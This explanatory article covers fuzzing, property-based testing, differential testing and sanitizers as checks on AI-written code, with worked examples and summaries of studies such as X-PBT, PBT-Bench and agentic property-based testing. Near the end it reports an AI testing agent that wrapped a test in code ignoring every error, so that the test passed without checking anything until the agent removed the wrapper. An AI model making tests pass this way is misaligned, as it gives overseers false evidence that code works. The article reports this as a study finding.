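# Fuzzing, property-based testing, differential testing and sanitizers as checks on AI-written code

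## What example tests miss, and how the other checks work

Property-based testing, fuzzing, differential testing and sanitizers are four automatic methods for finding faults in programs. Programmers used all of them well before AI models could write working code. They matter for AI-written code because people usually put it into use once it passes a set of example-based tests. An example-based test fixes one input and the output expected for it. A sorting function, for example, passes if it turns the list 2, 10, 5, 4 into 2, 4, 5, 10. Such tests are quick to write and easy to read, but a program can pass hundreds of them and still be wrong.

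Example tests can miss a fault even in a program as small as a run-length encoder, which shortens text by replacing each run of one character with the length of the run and the character, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b". The matching decoder reads a number, then a character, and writes the character that many times. Suppose an AI model has written both in Python, and the tests supplied with the task use only letters. They require "aaab" to give "3a1b", "ab" to give "1a1b", and twelve z's to give "12z". The encoder passes all three, but it has a fault that appears when the text contains a digit. It turns "1" into "11", meaning one 1, and the decoder, which treats every digit as part of a count, reads a count of eleven with no character after it. The result is worse for "1a", which the encoder turns into "111a", because the decoder then returns 111 a's with no error message.

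### Inputs and oracles

To find a fault, a test needs an input that triggers it and an oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever determines whether a program's output on a given input is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. In an example-based test, the oracle is the expected output that somebody wrote down, and it applies to only one input.

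Example tests can cover only a small share of possible inputs. There are about 60 million five-character strings of lower-case letters and digits, and a test with three examples checks only three of them. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as using a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite range of possible executions. David MacIver, who wrote the Python testing library Hypothesis, says in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019) that programmers give example tests general names, as if they had checked a rule, when they have checked one scenario with many accidental details.

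Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who doesn't think of an edge case when writing the tests has probably not thought of it when writing the program either. If so, faults will be more common among the inputs that the tests leave out.

A few lines of code can generate millions of test inputs, but nobody can write down the expected output for each one. Testing at that scale needs an automatic oracle, which is a way to judge whether an output is correct. Barr and colleagues classify these oracles by their source. A specified oracle uses a formal statement of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program's purpose, because it detects only obvious failures such as crashes.

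### Property-based testing

A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. For the run-length pair, the natural property is decode(encode(s)) = s, meaning that encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text. The input is also the expected output, so nobody has to supply one separately. Property-based testing checks such a property on many inputs, which are produced by code called a generator. The method began with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes (2000) described. It tried each property on 100 random cases by default, starting with small ones, and printed the first case that broke the property.

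Given a generator of short strings of letters and digits, the round-trip property fails on the run-length pair almost at once, perhaps on "q7xd2". The cause is hard to see in a string like that, because four of its five characters aren't needed for the failure. Property-based testing libraries therefore shrink a failing input: they try simpler variants, keep any that still fail, and stop when they find nothing simpler. Here the library drops the letters and one of the two digits, then replaces the remaining digit with the simplest character that still fails. Hypothesis simplifies characters towards "0", according to its *What you can generate and how*, so it would report the failure on "0", which the encoder turns into "10". MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain that Hypothesis shrinks the sequence of random choices behind the string and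 then runs the generator again, so every shrunk input is one the generator could have produced.

A shrunk input often points directly to the cause of a failure. MacIver's essay describes a password-hashing library that Hypothesis users tested by varying six settings. In the reported failure, every setting had its smallest permitted value except the hash length, which was 513, one more than the 512 that an internal buffer in the library could hold.

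The round-trip property is still only a partial oracle. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged satisfies it for every string. So does an encoder that writes "1a1a1a1b" for "aaab" and compresses nothing. The example test with "3a1b" rejects both. *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, reports on 30 interviews with users of property-based testing at the trading firm Jane Street. One of them called it "not a good idea" to use QuickCheck in isolation. But in 10 of the interviews, developers said that property-based tests had found bugs that other methods had not. In 16, they said that working out what to specify slowed them down.

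A property-based test sometimes exposes a bug before it can check the property. The Hypothesis tutorial *The Encode/Decode invariant* applies the round-trip test to a run-length encoder from the code collection Rosetta Code. The encoder handles digits correctly because it stores counts and characters as separate items in a list, but it crashed on the empty string before there was anything to compare.

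### How the generator decides the result

The digit fault also shows how much a property-based test owes to its generator. If the generator builds strings from the letters a to z, the property holds on every one of them, and a billion cases reveal no more than a hundred. If it draws five characters evenly from the 26 letters and 10 digits, the chance that a string contains at least one digit is

1 − (26/36)^5 ≈ 0.80

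and any string with a digit in it exposes the fault, because the decoder's output never contains digits. Three such strings miss it less than 1% of the time.

The widest possible generator is not the best one. Unicode, the standard set of the world's characters, has room for about 1.1 million. A five-character string drawn evenly from that range contains one of the ten ordinary digits about once in 22,000 tries, so a run of 100 strings would nearly always miss a bug that appears only when the string contains a digit.

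Claessen and Hughes had met the problem with their own tool, QuickCheck. They tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, and QuickCheck discarded every random list that was not sorted. The test passed on 100 cases, but 43% of them were insertions into an empty list, and in another run only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element, because short lists are far more likely to be sorted by chance. They fixed this by writing a generator that built sorted lists directly. Experienced users still have this problem. One Jane Street developer told Goldstein and colleagues about a bug in published code that the property-based tests had missed because the generator never produced the relevant case. Eleven participants in their study admitted that they thought less than they should about whether their tests were effective.

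### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. Its founding study began when noise on a telephone line during a storm put stray characters into one researcher's commands and crashed standard Unix programs. To test this deliberately, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote a program named fuzz that produced random characters. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, they report feeding its output to 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. Roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed or hung on each version they tested fully.

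Their oracle was implicit. A run failed if the program crashed or looped forever, and passed if it ended normally, whatever it printed. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. Watching for crashes is complete, since a crash is never correct, but it is far from sound, since it also accepts wrong output.

Random bytes can crash the run-length decoder. Given the input "7", it tries to read a character past the end of the text, and a Python program that doesn't handle this stops with an error. Given "9999999999a", it tries to produce about ten billion a's and may run out of memory. A clear error message about malformed input would be correct in both cases.

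Fuzzing the encoder, by contrast, does not find the digit fault. Random bytes include digits, so the fuzzer soon generates an input that triggers the fault, but the encoder prints something like "11" and exits normally. The fuzzer records a success because it has no oracle to check the output. A round-trip test restricted to letters has an oracle but misses the fault because it never generates a digit.

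Purely random input also rarely gets past a program's first checks. Of the 256 possible byte values, 246 are not digits, so a decoder that requires its input to start with a digit will reject 96% of random inputs at the first byte, without running the rest of its code. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) reported that random characters rarely exercised any part of a C compiler beyond the first stage, which splits the text into words and symbols. He set out seven levels of test input, from random characters up through grammatically correct programs to programs modelled on real ones, and each level reached deeper code. Many current fuzzers partly overcome this problem automatically by keeping and altering inputs that reach new parts of the program.

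Fuzzing and property-based testing overlap, because the property being tested can be that the program does not crash. In practice, they differ in scale. Developers at Jane Street ran property-based tests with every build, for between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds each. They ran fuzzers on whole systems for hours or days.

### Differential testing

Differential testing means running two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. One of them is often a reference implementation, a program that the tester already trusts. An input on which the two behave differently is called a divergence. McKeeman developed the method on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL and described it in his 1998 paper. He presented it as a way to reduce the work of judging test results, because a computer makes millions of comparisons and people examine only the few that show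 a difference. At Jane Street, the most common kind of property was a comparison with a reference implementation, which developers described in 17 of the 30 interviews.

For the run-length pair, the harness (the code that feeds in the inputs and compares the results) runs each string through a trusted encoder and decoder and through the new ones. On "1", the trusted pair returns "1" and the new pair returns an error, which exposes the fault. The harness must compare only the decoded texts. A correct encoder has to separate its counts from the digits in the text, perhaps by writing "3:a1:b", so its encoded form will differ from the new encoder's even on strings that both pairs handle correctly. McKeeman warned of such false alarms, because the C standard lets compilers differ in many places.

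Differential testing can't detect a mistake that both programs make. That could easily happen here, because the fault lies in the format "3a1b" itself, and a second programmer who followed it would probably write a decoder with the same defect. How often independent programs make the same mistake seems to depend on the kind of fault. Regehr, a compiler researcher, reported that his group had found some 300 bugs in C compilers by differential testing and had never seen two independent compilers give the same wrong result. He attributed this to the bugs being deep inside the compilers' optimizers. By contrast, Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, discussed cases in which all the compilers are wrong. His examples concern double rounding, where a program rounds a number twice and gets a different result than it would by rounding once.

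### Undefined behaviour and sanitizers

Some faults don't change a program's output, at least at first. The C and C++ standards don't require any particular result for certain operations, which programmers call undefined behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counted 191 kinds of it in the 1999 C standard, including following a null pointer (a pointer to no object) and overflowing a signed integer. In an example from the paper, compilers of the time treated (x+1) > x as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. A program that relies on undefined behaviour may give the right answer now and a wrong one after a change of compiler or settings, so its output is weak evidence that the code is correct.

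A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into a program to report memory errors or undefined behaviour when they occur. The best-known sanitizer, described in *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), checks before each memory access whether the program may access that address. By 2012 it had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser, and it slowed programs by 73% on average. The typical slowdown is twofold, according to LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*. Other sanitizers detect other kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow.

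Now suppose the model writes the run-length encoder in C and reserves an output buffer exactly as long as the input. C ends each text with a zero byte, so "aaab" takes five bytes, and its encoded form "3a1b" fits because it also takes five. But "ab" takes three bytes and "1a1b" takes five, so the program writes two bytes past the end of its buffer. An ordinary run usually won't reveal the error, because memory blocks typically begin at multiples of eight bytes and the two extra bytes land in unused space. The program prints "1a1b" and the example test passes. A longer text without repeats overruns the buffer by much more and may damage neighbouring data, and the program may then crash later, crash somewhere else, or not crash at all. With AddressSanitizer switched on, the test with "ab" stops at the first byte written past the end of the buffer and produces an error report. Serebryany and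 colleagues state that the tool catches every access inside the guard zone it places around each such block.

The sanitizer did this with an existing example test. It added a second oracle for that test's input but generated no inputs itself, so it would have reported nothing if the tests had contained only "aaab" and the twelve z's.

| Technique | Source of the inputs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | Whoever writes the test, one at a time | The expected output written for that input |
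| Property-based testing | A generator | A property, which someone has to state |
| Fuzzing | A generator, usually run for much longer | A crash, a hang or another detectable error |
| Differential testing | None of its own; any generator will do | The output of another program |
| Sanitizer | None of its own; any test or fuzzer will do | A memory error or undefined behaviour during the run |

Testers can mix these parts. A fuzzer combined with a sanitizer detects memory errors that do not crash the program, and testers who cannot formulate a property can use a reference implementation instead.

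### Mutation analysis

A test can pass because the program is right or because the test is weak. To tell which, a tester can use mutation analysis, which means planting small bugs in the program and counting how many the test catches. Developers at Jane Street mentioned doing this in 7 of the 30 interviews. The Hypothesis tutorial plants one bug by deleting the line that resets the count when a new character begins. The round-trip test then fails, and the library reports the input "110", which comes back as "1100".

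The same deletion in this section's encoder turns "aaab" into "3a3b". The example test for "aaab" catches it, but the tests for "ab" and the twelve z's do not, because the count never has to fall in either string. A round-trip test on random five-letter strings also catches it. About 11% of such strings contain the same letter twice in a row and a different letter later, so a run of 100 strings is almost certain to include one. Mutation analysis would therefore rate this letters-only test highly, even though the test cannot find the digit fault. The analysis rates a test against the bugs someone thought to plant, and a tester who forgot about digits when writing the generator is likely to forget them again when choosing the bugs.

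## Property-based tests on programs that had passed their unit tests

Researchers have run property-based tests on AI-written programs that had already passed example-based tests, to see what the earlier tests missed. Most of this work uses HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 tasks, each with a written description and an average of 7.7 unit tests, and MBPP has 974 tasks. In both collections, the unit tests are example-based tests of a single function. Both also include a reference solution for every task, and a model solves a task if its program passes all the tests.

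Those tests were lenient. In 2023 Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang published EvalPlus, which used large-scale differential testing: it generated many more inputs for each task and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* that HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval, has about 80 times as many tests as the original and cut the scores of the models of that time by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. MBPP+ is the corresponding extension of MBPP.

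The original collections can no longer separate strong models. GPT-4, working in a multi-agent system, had already solved 96.3% of HumanEval and 91.8% of MBPP at the first attempt. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) instead examines which tasks six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, consistently fail. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* notes that most of the prominent benchmarks of this type have needed a stronger second version. When scores are this high, the wrong programs that pass can outnumber the programs that fail. If 96 of 100 programs pass and 5% of those are wrong, the tests have rejected four programs and accepted about five wrong ones.

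### X-PBT

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs that had passed their unit tests failed property-based tests. Their method, X-PBT, uses an AI model to write the property-based tests for each task. The programs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and the tasks from HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed a property. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from late 2025, so current models may do better.

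On MBPP+, the researchers also looked at programs that had passed a held-out test suite as well. Of these, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed a property. This is the more telling result, because the held-out tests had already had a chance to expose the faults. (The two ranges cover different sets of programs, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of faults that the held-out tests caught.)

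A faulty program can pass a large suite of example tests because the suite lacks the right input or because an expected output is wrong. Adding inputs doesn't fix the second problem. Holloway and colleagues audited failures by hand and found that 26% exposed genuine bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. When the expected outputs come from the reference solution, as they do in EvalPlus, a mistake in that solution also appears in the tests, which then pass programs that make the same mistake and fail correct ones. A property that restates the task description can contradict the reference solution because it isn't derived from it.

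A property-based test can also fail because the property is wrong, so the failure rates are not bug rates. When Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests for 16 HumanEval tasks, they had to remove at least one defective test in 5 of the tasks. Left in place, those tests could have failed correct programs. A failure rate of a few percent therefore depends heavily on how carefully someone checks the properties.

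The choice of testing model could distort the rates too. A model that misreads a task may repeat the mistake in both its program and its property, and the test then passes. Holloway and colleagues checked for this bias with a round robin, in which different models took turns writing the properties. They concluded that the failure rates were not a product of models judging their own code, though the check can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

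Attempts to repair programs offer indirect evidence that failed properties often point to real faults. In *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired an agent that writes and revises a program with another that tests it against properties. The pair solved 23.1% to 37.3% more tasks at the first attempt than methods that rely on example tests. If most of the failures had been false alarms, revising programs to satisfy the properties should have made them worse.

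### A reference solution with a fault

Some of HumanEval's own solutions pass their unit tests but are wrong. Tanaka and colleagues ran the HumanEval+ tests on all 164 solutions, and 21 failed.

One of the 21 belongs to task 95, which asks for a function named check_dict_case. Its input is a Python dictionary, a collection of keys with a value stored under each. The function must return True if all the keys are lower-case strings or all are upper-case strings. Otherwise, and also for an empty dictionary, it must return False. A person wrote this solution, not an AI model:

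```python
def check_dict_case(dict):
    if len(dict.keys()) == 0:
        return False
    else:
        state = "start"
        for key in dict.keys():
            if isinstance(key, str) == False:
                state = "mixed"
                break
            if state == "start":
                if key.isupper():
                    state = "upper"
                elif key.islower():
                    state = "lower"
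                else:
                    break
            elif (state == "upper" and not key.isupper()) or \
                 (state == "lower" and not key.islower()):
                state = "mixed"
                break
            else:
                break
        return state == "upper" or state == "lower"
```

The variable `state` records the case of the first key, and the loop should compare every later key with it. But the final `else: break` ends the loop as soon as the second key matches the first, so the program never checks the third. Deleting those two lines fixes the bug.

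The task description comes with examples, and the program handles them correctly:

| Keys, in order | Correct result | Key at which the program stops |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | True | Second |
| a, A, B | False | Second |
| Name, Age, City | False | First |
| STATE, ZIP | True | Second |

In the two examples that should return False, the offending key comes first or second. The unit tests have the same gap.

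One property follows directly from the task description: a dictionary with at least one upper-case key and at least one lower-case key must return False. In Hypothesis, a test of it could look like this:

```python
from string import ascii_letters
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

letters = st.text(alphabet=ascii_letters, min_size=1, max_size=1)

@given(st.dictionaries(letters, st.just(0)))
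def test_mixed_case_returns_false(d):
    has_upper = any(key.isupper() for key in d)
    has_lower = any(key.islower() for key in d)
    if has_upper and has_lower:
        assert check_dict_case(d) == False
```

The generator builds dictionaries whose keys are single letters and whose values are all 0. Hypothesis soon finds a failing dictionary, perhaps one with seven keys, and should shrink it to `{"A": 0, "B": 0, "a": 0}`. The program reads `A`, finds that `B` matches, and returns True before checking `a`. No counterexample has fewer keys, because the program returns the correct answer for every dictionary with one or two.

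The single-letter keys matter a great deal. With three such keys, the first two have the same case and the third has the other about a quarter of the time. Now suppose that each key has five letters and that every letter is equally likely to be upper or lower case. A key is then entirely lower case only once in 32 tries, and the chance that three keys expose the fault is

2 × (1/32)^3 = 1/16,384

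so a run of 100 dictionaries would miss it more than 99% of the time. The property would be the same in both tests.

The choice of property also matters. Tanaka and colleagues print one property that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for this task, that the program returns True for a dictionary with only lower-case keys. The faulty program satisfies this property for every such dictionary. Their tests did catch the fault, so another property must have exposed it.

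### Sixteen faults, tested both ways

Task 95 was one of 16 on which Tanaka and colleagues compared AI-written property-based tests with AI-written example tests. They started from the 21 reference solutions that had failed and dropped five whose task descriptions were too ambiguous to tell what counted as a bug. The faults were therefore in HumanEval's own solutions, so the results don't show how often AI-written code is wrong.

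Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test from the function's heading and description. For property-based tests, the prompt had it act as a tester, use Hypothesis, and look for properties that the function should satisfy. In one task, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's properties included that the function returns False for an empty list or a list of one number, and that two numbers exactly the threshold apart do not count as close. It typically wrote three to five properties per task, compared with 10 to 20 example tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed or if the program ran for more than 15 seconds.

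| Tests that detected the fault | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 9 |
| Only property-based tests | 2 |
| Only example tests | 2 |
| Neither kind | 3 |

Each kind of test thus found 11 of the 16 faults, or 68.75%, and together they found 13, or 81.25%.

As with task 95, only the property-based tests detected the fault in a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The function calls itself twice at each step, so it needs about 30 million calls for the 35th number and about 10^21 for the hundredth. Only the property-based test ran out of time, because its generator produced inputs up to 100 while the example tests stopped at 35. The property printed for this task requires only that the result is not negative. An example test with the input 100 would also have exposed the fault.

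The example tests caught bugs in two functions that the property-based tests missed. One function, which replaces spaces with underscores, turned two spaces at the end of a text into one underscore. An example test contained exactly two spaces, but the generator never produced such a string. The other function, which must return one value for prime numbers and another for the rest, treated zero and negative numbers as primes. The examples included 0, −1 and −7, but the model had restricted all its generators for that task to numbers from 1 upwards.

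Neither kind of test caught the remaining three faults. One appears when a function that computes 2^n modulo p receives n = 0 and p = 1, a combination that no test included. The other two involve very large integers, and the tests stopped at around 1,000. In all seven tasks where at least one kind of test missed the fault, it did so because it lacked a suitable input. That is a poor result for property-based testing, whose main advantage is supposed to be its range of inputs. An AI model that writes a generator sets the limits on its inputs, and it can leave out zero just as a person can.

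Sixteen tasks are too few to show which kind of test is better. The two methods gave different results on only four tasks, with each method doing better on two, so the researchers' significance test gave p = 1.00. The 95% confidence interval for 11 successes out of 16 is also wide, with a true detection rate of about 41% to 89%. The result is limited further because the researchers included only faults that HumanEval+ had already exposed and that involved boundary values, slow performance or particular input structures.

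Before counting, they also discarded the tests that were wrong, which were 7 of 146 property-based tests (about 5%) and 48 of 468 example tests (about 10%). The discarded example tests came from 12 of the 16 tasks. To write an example test, a model has to work out the correct output itself, and it often got this wrong. It doesn't need to do that to write a property, which may be a greater practical advantage than any difference in detection rates. But someone who doesn't yet have a correct program would find it harder to tell which tests to discard.

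### A study of two older models

*From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025) applied property-based testing to code from StarCoder and CodeLlama, two open models from 2023 that are far weaker than current ones. Bose took 100 tasks from each benchmark and asked the models to list the properties a correct solution must have, then to write solutions with that list in the prompt. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into Hypothesis tests. Between 70% and 76% of the listed properties were valid, and 9% to 13% of the necessary ones were missing.

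On MBPP, 52% of StarCoder's solutions satisfied all the properties, 30% satisfied some, and 18% failed outright. Bose argues that unit tests overestimate correctness, because StarCoder's score on them was 58.8%. That score, however, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes, which is naturally higher than the chance for a single attempt. The single-attempt scores give a different picture:

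| Model and benchmark | Passed the example tests at the first attempt | Satisfied all properties |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, MBPP | 49.1% | 52% |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | 53.5% | 48% |
| StarCoder, HumanEval | 46.0% | 49% |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 50.0% | 43% |

By this comparison, the properties were stricter than the examples for CodeLlama and more lenient for StarCoder. Overall pass rates also don't show whether the same programs passed both kinds of test. If 49% pass one and 52% pass the other, the two groups could be almost identical or barely overlap. X-PBT avoids this problem by starting with the programs that passed their unit tests.

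### What the fifty-fold ratio measures

Evidence from ordinary software looks much more favourable to property-based testing. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and ran a mutation analysis on the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many planted bugs as the average unit test.

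The fifty-fold ratio compares a single property-based test with a single unit test. A property-based test runs on many inputs (100 by default in Hypothesis), while a unit test usually runs on one or a few, so some of the advantage is expected from running the code more often. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio holds after controlling for coverage, so the advantage isn't explained by property-based tests reaching more of the code.

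A per-test average also leaves out how many tests of each kind a project has. If a project has 1,000 unit tests that catch an average of 0.1 planted bugs each, and ten property-based tests that catch an average of five each, the ratio is fifty to one, but the unit tests make 100 catches in total and the property-based tests make 50. The ratio also excludes the time it takes to work out what each property should be.

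Planted bugs are also easier to catch than many real ones. Ravi and Coblenz found that property-based tests that look for exceptions, check types, or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times more effective than other kinds. An exception is Python's signal that something has gone wrong, and testing for one requires almost no knowledge of what the program should do. Such tests probably did well because many small random changes make a program crash or return the wrong type of value. The fault in check_dict_case does neither, since the program returns an ordinary True.

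Of the planted bugs that the tests found in the study, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Longer runs add little for bugs like these, but finding a fault that appears once in 16,384 inputs takes either a much longer run or a better generator.

### Whole applications

Coding agents now build complete applications from a product description, and a twenty-line function is a poor model of that work. Shukla and colleagues ran property-based tests on 25 such applications from the ViBench benchmark. Two versions of a testing agent, both using Claude Opus 5, wrote the properties. One version saw only the code and followed a method that Maaz and colleagues had used on established Python packages. The other had to write properties from the product description before opening the code.

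The two agents' tests pointed to 169 distinct candidate bugs, nearly seven per application. The agent that began with the description found 126 of them with 566 tests, and the one that saw only the code found 113 with 1,384 tests. Both agents found only 70 of the same bugs. Those that only the first agent found tended to violate the intended workflow, such as wrong calculations or illogical sequences of steps. Almost half of those that only the second agent found involved malformed or out-of-range input.

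These applications had not first passed a set of example tests, so the 169 candidates don't show what such tests would have missed. Another instance of Claude Opus 5 did most of the judging. It received the 397 failing tests without being told which agent had written them, and linked 379 to a bug. People checked a sample of 25 candidates. The false alarm rate of about 5% therefore rests largely on a model's assessment of tests that the same model had written.

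The small overlap between the two lists is easier to trust because the same reviewer judged both. Each agent missed at least a quarter of the candidates, although both used the same model and had no limit on how many generated inputs they could run. Their findings depended on which properties they wrote, so the 169 don't include any bug that neither agent had a property for.

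## How well AI models write properties and input generators

Programmers rarely write properties by hand, so a property-based check on AI-written code, such as X-PBT, usually depends on how well a model can write the properties and generators. Researchers have mostly measured this ability on human-written software, either by planting bugs in established libraries or by looking for bugs already there. Their results show how many bugs a model's tests can find and how many false alarms they raise, but not how often AI-written code is wrong. Established libraries also have documentation describing what each function should do, while a program that a model has just written may come with little more than the request that produced it.

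### Planted bugs in 40 Python libraries

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and grouped into 100 problems. For each problem, an AI agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, which all pass, and writes its own tests. A bug counts as found if at least one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove only that bug.

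The researchers chose bugs that Hypothesis's default generators would seldom trigger, and graded them by what a test needs in order to trigger the bug within 200 inputs:

| Level | Bugs | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | At most one condition on the input, such as a range of values |
| 2 | 184 | Several conditions at once, such as a range, a structure and an order of operations |
| 3 | 94 | A sequence of function calls, or a comparison between several runs |

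Each model worked with two different prompts. The general prompt asked for a test that would fail now and pass after a fix, and did not mention property-based testing. The Hypothesis prompt required property-based tests, listed common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests based on the documentation. The scores are the average share of a problem's bugs that the model found:

| Model | General prompt | Hypothesis prompt |
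|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most from the Hypothesis prompt, largely because it stopped early with the general prompt, after an average of two tests per problem, compared with 22 with the Hypothesis prompt. The few tests it wrote with the general prompt found at least one bug in 97% of the problems, but all of the bugs in only 12%. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis but left out the list of properties gave almost the same score as the full Hypothesis prompt, 81.0%, so Opus evidently didn't need the list. For GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek, the difference between the general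 and Hypothesis prompts could be due to chance. Grok did worse with the Hypothesis prompt, and that difference is probably not due to chance.

Level 3 bugs were the hardest to find. With the Hypothesis prompt, Opus found 88% of the level 1 bugs and 76% of the level 3 bugs, while Grok found 53% and 30%.

These percentages are not estimates of how many real bugs a model would find, because the researchers filtered the problems. Dropping those that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 had solved completely made the benchmark harder, while leaving out bugs that no property-based test could expose made it easier.

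### A generator for one of the hardest bugs

For 363 of the 365 bugs, at least one of the original eight models succeeded in at least two of three runs with at least one of the two prompts. One of the two exceptions is in tomlkit, a library that reads and writes TOML, a configuration file format. This bug closely resembles a real one. A script from an old tomlkit bug report fails on version 0.7.2, passes on 0.8.0, and fails again when the researchers plant their bug in a recent version.

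A TOML file groups its settings into tables. The heading `[a.s0]` opens part `s0` of table `a`, and the parts of a table don't have to be next to each other:

```toml
[a.s0]
v = 0
[b.s1]
v = 1
[a.s2]
v = 2
[a.s3]
v = 3
```

The library should read this file and write it back unchanged. When it reaches `a.s3`, it merges it with the preceding `a.s2` and should store the result in the last position that table `a` occupies. The planted bug stores it in the first position instead. The merged parts therefore overwrite `a.s0`, and `a.s2` appears twice in the output, which TOML forbids.

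The property is an ordinary round trip, so the difficulty lies in the generator. Suppose it writes files with four headings and draws each table name at random, with every name equally likely. A file triggers the bug if the first, third and fourth names are the same and the second is different. How often that happens depends on how many names there are to choose from:

| Possible table names | Chance for one file | Chance that 200 files include one |
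|---|---|---|
| Any three letters | 1 in 309 million | Less than 1 in a million |
| Any single letter | 1 in 703 | 25% |
| a, b or c | 1 in 13.5 | More than 99.99% |

A test with the smallest set of names could look like this:

```python
import tomlkit
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

@settings(max_examples=200)
@given(st.lists(st.sampled_from("abc"), min_size=4, max_size=8))
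def test_round_trip(names):
    text = "".join(f"[{name}.s{i}]\nv = {i}\n"
                   for i, name in enumerate(names))
    assert tomlkit.dumps(tomlkit.parse(text)) == text
```

The generator numbers the parts so that no heading occurs twice and every file is valid. A tester could write it without knowing about the bug, and only has to read in the documentation that a table may be split up and then make split tables common among the inputs.

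Jing and colleagues classified 160 cases in which a model given the Hypothesis prompt missed a bug. In 31% of them, the generator drew from the wrong range, for example from all integers when only those from 32,768 to 65,535 would trigger the bug. In another 31%, the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. Hypothesis's `assume` command discards any input that doesn't meet a condition, and Sonnet 4.6 used it to discard pairs of equal values in a test where the bug appeared only when two values were equal. Wrong assertions accounted for 21% of the misses, compared with 59% of the misses with the general prompt.

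The other bug that no model found reliably is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that can be searched in both directions. It appears when a program updates one such dictionary with another. Finding it doesn't take a special generator, because about 70% of default inputs trigger it once a test makes that call, but the models rarely wrote tests that made it.

Pooling tests caught more bugs because different models and prompts missed different ones. Sonnet 4.6's tests from the Hypothesis prompt reliably found 86.8% of the bugs. Adding its tests from the general prompt raised this to 95.1%, and pooling the tests from all eight models and both prompts raised it to 99.5%.

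### False alarms from wrongly inferred properties

PBT-Bench doesn't penalise a test that fails on correct code, because such a test simply earns no credit. In practice, somebody has to investigate every failure. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, measured how often that effort pays off. They built an agent that tests existing Python code in six steps:

1. It works out whether its target is a file, a module or a single function.
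2. It reads the target's code and documentation.
3. It proposes properties that the documentation, the comments or other code that uses the target clearly supports.
4. It writes Hypothesis tests. If a generator can't cover exactly the valid inputs, the agent should leave some out rather than include invalid ones.
5. It runs the tests. After a failure, it considers whether the input is realistic and whether the code really promises the property, and if not, it revises the test. After a pass, it checks that the test was meaningful.
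6. It reports any failure it believes to be a bug, with the failing input and a short script that reproduces it.

One function the agent tested, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services, splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent wrote the property that joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary. Hypothesis reduced the failure to a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one, for which the function returned the first entry twice. The maintainers accepted a fix.

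The check on passing tests in step 5 can matter as much as the check on failures. Maaz and colleagues describe a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that ignored every error. After the agent noticed and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

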